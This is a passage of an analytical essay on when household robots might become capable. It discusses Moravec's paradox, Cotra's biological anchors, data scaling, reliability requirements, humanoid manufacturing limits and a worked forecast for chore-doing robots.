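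Rivière and Denain consider transfer the main bottleneck. For example, Physical Intelligence's robot could unlock a door with a key, but it had probably trained on that lock. A warehouse can make money from a robot with narrow skills, but a household robot has to keep working when its owner buys new pans or moves the furniture.

Laundry and tidying were the only household tasks with good evidence of transfer to new homes and objects. In the largest laundry deployment, DYNA Robotics' machines folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% of the towels met the required standard. The deployment was still narrow, because towels are much more alike than clothes.

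Robots were typically three to ten times slower than people. Rivière and Denain point out that a robot can make up for this by working 20 hours a day. In that time, a robot at a third of human speed does 6.7 hours' worth of human work, which is nearly enough, but one at a tenth of human speed does only two hours' worth.

Robots have since become better at learning new tasks. GR00T 2 succeeded 95% of the time after five demonstrations and 40% of the time without any. However, robots fail at roughly 88% of household tasks according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a figure Ticong (2026) reported in April in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*. These results come from different tasks with different amounts of help. Neither comes from months of work in unfamiliar homes, so neither is a good reason to move a household task into the top two grades.

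### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec observed that computers could match adults at checkers or intelligence tests but not a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that this was because evolution had been improving perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, but abstract thought for only perhaps 100,000.

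Erdil expects a skill to be hard to automate if it is old and if being better at it helped animals survive and reproduce, so that natural selection kept improving it. He thinks age alone is not enough, because communication is old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Skills that meet both conditions vary little between people, which makes them seem easy. Nearly everyone can climb stairs, for example, while a few mathematicians are many times more productive than the rest.

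In December 2024, Erdil predicted that AI would automate much of mathematics, software engineering and digital art before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons. Events have followed roughly that order so far. Gwern (2026) says in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* that language models write, code and reason well but remain "physically incompetent".

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, objects in Normal Tech's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has tested the paradox. A test would take a sample of all tasks and compare how hard each one is for people and for machines. Researchers mostly discuss tasks that are hard for only one of the two. They ignore thousands that are easy for both, such as judging how bright a picture is, and others that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Leaving these out makes difficulty for people and difficulty for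 machines look opposed even if they are not.

Narayanan also doubts that the paradox can predict anything. Its supporters used to cite computer vision as an example of a hard problem, until neural networks made rapid progress on it around 2012. Most of the ideas behind those networks dated from the 1980s. He warns that the paradox gives false comfort about robots, since a similar breakthrough could happen in robotics.

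His point about selection is a good argument against a general law, but it is weaker against Erdil, who is predicting the order in which AI will take over paid work that people still do. Tasks that computers already do easily are irrelevant to that prediction.

Walking is harder for Erdil to explain. Animals walked for hundreds of millions of years before humans folded clothes, yet robots can learn to walk in minutes of simulation, while the best laundry-folding robot started with tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. Erdil could reply that animals still run better than robots, and that folding relies on hands and eyes that are themselves highly evolved. A simpler explanation is that simulators model the contact between a foot and the ground better than the contact between fingers and cloth. If so, a better simulator could greatly speed up progress in manipulation, however old the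 skill is.

### From computation to a date

Cotra based her forecast of when transformative AI will arrive on six guesses at the compute needed to train it, known as biological anchors. One is based on evolution and another on the genome. As Epoch AI explains, a third is the computation a human brain performs by age 32, and the other three start from the brain's FLOP/s and use scaling laws to estimate how much compute it would take to train a model of that size. Cotra gave the six a combined weight of 90% and left 10% for the possibility that all of them were too low.

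A human brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in a billion seconds. CeSIA reports that Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor is much higher, around 10²⁸ FLOP, and notes that machines are often less efficient than their natural counterparts. Cotra gave this anchor only 5% of the weight.

The anchors based on the brain's speed use a formula like this:

training compute = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per sample × number of samples

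A sample is one attempt long enough to show whether the model did well. A model that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and needs a trillion samples would take 10²⁷ FLOP to train if each sample lasts a second, or 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP if each lasts a minute.

Cotra then estimated how fast the requirement would fall as algorithms improved, and how fast affordable computation would grow as chips got cheaper and companies spent more. The forecast date is when affordable computation reaches the requirement. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains that the last step is simple division. Changing the requirement can move the date substantially, as Shor's use of the bee comparison did.

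According to Astral Codex Ten, most of Cotra's premises held up well, but her median forecast of around 2050 was about twenty years too late. A passage from its review, quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, attributes the error to her estimate of algorithmic progress, which was 30% a year when the true rate was about 200%. Over six years, 30% annual progress makes training about five times more efficient, while 200% makes it 729 times more efficient. Her estimate relied mainly on one paper about an image-recognition task, where researchers had already made the easiest improvements.

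*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* is more critical, arguing that estimating the compute needed was the hard part and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Predicting chip prices well does not help much if the compute estimate is wrong.

For robots, the formula's bigger weakness is that it counts the computation needed to learn from each sample but not the time needed to collect it. A trillion one-minute attempts would take a single robot about 1.9 million years. This was much less of a problem for language models because people had already written the text used to train them.

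The same method gives an estimate for a mouse. The more plausible estimates of what a mouse's brain computes by maturity run from 4 × 10¹⁶ to 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Multiplying by 10,000, the ratio between 10²⁸ and 10²⁴ for people, gives 4 × 10²⁰ to 4 × 10²² FLOP. Epoch AI's trend for robot models passed the upper figure in late 2022. If computation were the main obstacle, robots should now move roughly as well as mice. They don't, which suggests that the anchor leaves out something important, such as the mouse's evolved prior, its body or the right kind of experience.

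### Moravec's timetable

Moravec made forecasts specifically for robots and revised them within a few years. In his 1999 article *Rise of the Robots*, he expected lizard-like robots by 2010. In 2000 he moved the date for such general-purpose machines to about 2020, and *Robots, After All* (Moravec, 2003) gave approximate dates for all four levels.

| Level | 1999 forecast | 2003 forecast | Computing power, 2003 version | Main ability |
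|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard | 2010 | 2020 | 10,000 MIPS | Simple chores, following fixed programs |
| Mouse | No date | About 2033 | 300,000 MIPS | Learning from reward and punishment |
| Monkey | No date | About 2043 | 10 million MIPS | Rehearsing actions in a simulation |
| Human | 2040 | About 2053 | 300 million MIPS | Abstract reasoning |

The computing power arrived early. An H100 chip performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or about a billion MIPS, which is more than three times what Moravec thought a human-level robot would need. Gwern calls Moravec's 1988 forecast of the price of computing "remarkably accurate".

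The skills came later than Moravec predicted and in a different order. His 1999 list of chores for a lizard-like robot was vacuuming, dusting, delivering packages and taking out the garbage. Robot vacuum cleaners are now common and delivery robots are in pilot use, but as of February 2026 no robot had taken a bag out of an indoor bin, closed it and carried it outside. Yet in 2022 Wu and colleagues' four-legged robot learned to walk largely by rehearsing in a learned simulation, an ability Moravec had assigned to monkey-level robots. Robots also learn from reward, and language models reason, although no machine can yet do every simple chore.

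Moravec proposed a way to test his assumption that computing power was enough for robots to match brains. If it was wrong, he wrote, robots would still lack some skills even after they had the computing power of a whole brain. Robots do still lack some skills, but this does not show that brains have an ability computers lack, because Moravec estimated the computation needed to run a robot's mind and said much less about the experience needed to train it.

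### Ways robots could improve faster

General-purpose frontier models might learn to control robots themselves. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study for Anthropic, tested several on simulated and real robots. When the models directly specified each movement of a simulated arm, the best one completed 5.5% of kitchen tasks. None got a collapsed humanoid to stand up. Controlling a legged robot in real time would take about 83 decisions a second, but the models made fewer than one, so the simulator had to pause while they decided.

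The models did much better when they supervised a pretrained robot model. The combination still usually did worse than the robot model alone, though the strongest supervisors helped with tasks that the robot model could not do by itself. Newer models also did better overall. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored 0.115 on the combined benchmark, and the company's later Mythos Preview scored 0.389. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 64.9% on RoboDojo in November, which suggests that this progress has continued.

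Frontier models could also change how companies train robots. FAI's essay *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026) suggests that these models might build far more realistic simulators, work out people's exact movements from existing video, or invent better training methods. With any of these advances, capable robots could arrive sooner than a forecast based on today's scaling trends would suggest.

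So far the connection has been weak. Robot models typically contain a small vision-language model that only has to understand the instruction and recognise the objects. A better one therefore makes little difference to how the robot moves. The essay acknowledges that coding agents have not yet sped up robotics dramatically, which may mean that robots need real-world data that cleverness cannot replace.

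Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that AI systems doing AI research will find learning algorithms at least as sample-efficient as people. These would probably work on physical tasks too, because learning algorithms tend to transfer well even when trained networks do not. For example, the same algorithm can learn both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess can't play Go. For each job, 1,000 people could wear cameras for four months and record about 300 years of experience. Forethought guesses that AI could then learn most work in competitive industries within a year.

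If those people recorded 160 hours a month, they would produce 640,000 hours for a single job, more than GEN-1's whole pretraining collection. That seems feasible for common jobs. But Forethought treats human learning as proof that an efficient algorithm exists, and evolution gives people a lot of help in learning to move. Toddlers are born with spinal circuits for stepping and still need a lot of practice. An algorithm as good as a toddler's might need similar circuits, or equivalent pretraining, to learn as quickly.

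### Reliability, hands and factories

Robots have to work for a long time without help before most businesses will buy them. Moravec found that customers rejected a robot that got stuck after a month of perfect operation but would forgive a failure after six months. A household robot that does 20 tasks a day would attempt 3,600 in 180 days. To have an even chance of completing them all, it could fail only about once in 5,200 attempts, a success rate of 99.98%. With a 99% success rate, it would fail every five days on average.

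Homeowners may tolerate more mistakes than manufacturers, since a badly folded shirt does little harm. Rivière and Denain think a robot that handled laundry and cleaning with more than 90% reliability would have a large market even at $20,000. The acceptable failure rate depends on what goes wrong, and few people would keep a robot that broke a glass every week.

Touch may be less of an obstacle than Brooks suggests. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the creator of a set of challenges for household robots said he had expected turning a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force. Physical Intelligence's robot learned both from more demonstrations, using only cameras. But its average success rate across the challenges was only about 52%, so touch could still matter for reliability.

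Even a robot with excellent skills would take years to manufacture in large numbers. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that factories made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Output had been doubling every six months, but from a tiny base, and most of the robots were for research and marketing.

The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. A fairly simple humanoid needs six of one type, and the world makes about three million of those a year, enough for about 500,000 humanoids if no other industry uses any. More dexterous hands would make the shortage worse. Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if other companies followed it, each robot might need three times as many reducers.

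New factories take six to nine months to build in China at best, and two years or more in most Western countries. Denain and Rivière think that if demand for humanoids suddenly became almost unlimited at the end of 2027, the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. They assume people run the expansion, without help from superhuman AI or robots that build robots.

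Ten million humanoids working 20 hours a day at human speed would do the work of about 25 million people on eight-hour shifts, a small fraction of the billions who do physical work. A breakthrough in 2027 would therefore affect some industries by 2030 but leave most manual work to people for several more years. Robots with wheels and simple arms could spread faster, because they need fewer of the scarce parts.

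### What forecasters count as success

In January 2018, Brooks predicted on his blog that dexterous robot hands would become generally available no earlier than 2030 and, he hoped, by 2040. For a robot that can get around almost any American home, including its stairs and clutter, he predicted a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026, an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and an affordable one no earlier than 2035. These separate dates are useful because many forecasts don't distinguish a demonstration from a product. He also predicted that an AI system "at the level of a mouse", with a continuing existence from day to day, would arrive no earlier than 2030, but that prediction would be hard to judge without a clearer test.

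Survey forecasts depend heavily on the definition used. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For a question about every occupation, the date was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so most of the 69-year difference probably comes from the wording. Both questions cover mental as well as physical work, so they are a poor guide to robots in particular.

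In a 2016 survey, researchers expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee by about 2022. Physical Intelligence's robot now folds T-shirts and shorts with about 95% success but takes around five times as long as a person on simple items. The forecast has failed by the survey's definition, although it would have looked much better without the speed requirement.

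The forecasting site Metaculus has a long-running question on when general AI will arrive. To qualify, an AI system must assemble a detailed model car from written instructions and pass several other tests unrelated to robotics, so the date could come long after robots can build the car. In April 2026, Denain and Rivière released a set of questions with Metaculus that deal specifically with robotics.

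### A worked forecast for household chores

Suppose we want to know when a robot will succeed 99% of the time at simple chores, such as putting away shoes, in rooms it has not trained in. In Xiaomi's tests of four such chores, increasing the gripper recordings from 2,500 to 20,000 hours cut the failure rate from 47% to 25%. The data doubled three times, and failures fell by about 19% per doubling.

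Getting from 25% failures to 1% at that rate takes 15.3 more doublings:

20,000 hours × 2^15.3 ≈ 800 million hours

GEN-1 had about 500,000 hours of data in April 2026. If the largest collection doubles every year from there, it will reach 800 million hours around the end of 2036.

Compute would not be the limit unless it grew more slowly than the data. By the same rough count as before, training a five-billion-weight model on 800 million hours of data would take about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than a fifth of what Grok 4's training used in 2025. Developers would reach this by 2031 if they multiplied their compute by 4.5 each year from the 5 × 10²² FLOP estimated above.

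The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Date |
|---|---|
| Starting case: data doubles yearly, 99% success | End of 2036 |
| Compute grows tenfold a year | End of 2036 |
| Data doubles every six months | 2031 |
| Data doubles every two years | 2047 |
| Better algorithms also halve the data needed each year | 2031 |
| Practice on the robot halves the failure rate | 2033 |
| Each doubling cuts failures by 30% | 2030 |
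| Each doubling cuts failures by 10% | 2052 |
| 90% success is enough | Already reached |
| 99.9% success is required | 2047 |

The forecast date depends most on the required success rate and on how quickly failures fall as data grows. If each doubling of data cuts failures by 19%, each further tenfold cut takes about 11 doublings, or 11 years at one doubling a year. The 19% figure comes from one company's tests of four chores, and nobody knows whether it would hold over 15 more doublings. The forecast is more useful for comparing assumptions than for choosing a year. Even a correct date would be for a laboratory result, and production would come later.

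Data may grow faster than the starting case assumes. Generalist's dataset grew from 270,000 hours to more than 500,000 in about five months, which is faster than doubling every six months. Recording 800 million hours would take about 400,000 people a full working year and cost $16 billion at $20 an hour. A large technology company could afford that if it expected the result to work. A million robots recording eight hours a day would need only about 100 days, but companies would first have to make them reliable enough to sell.
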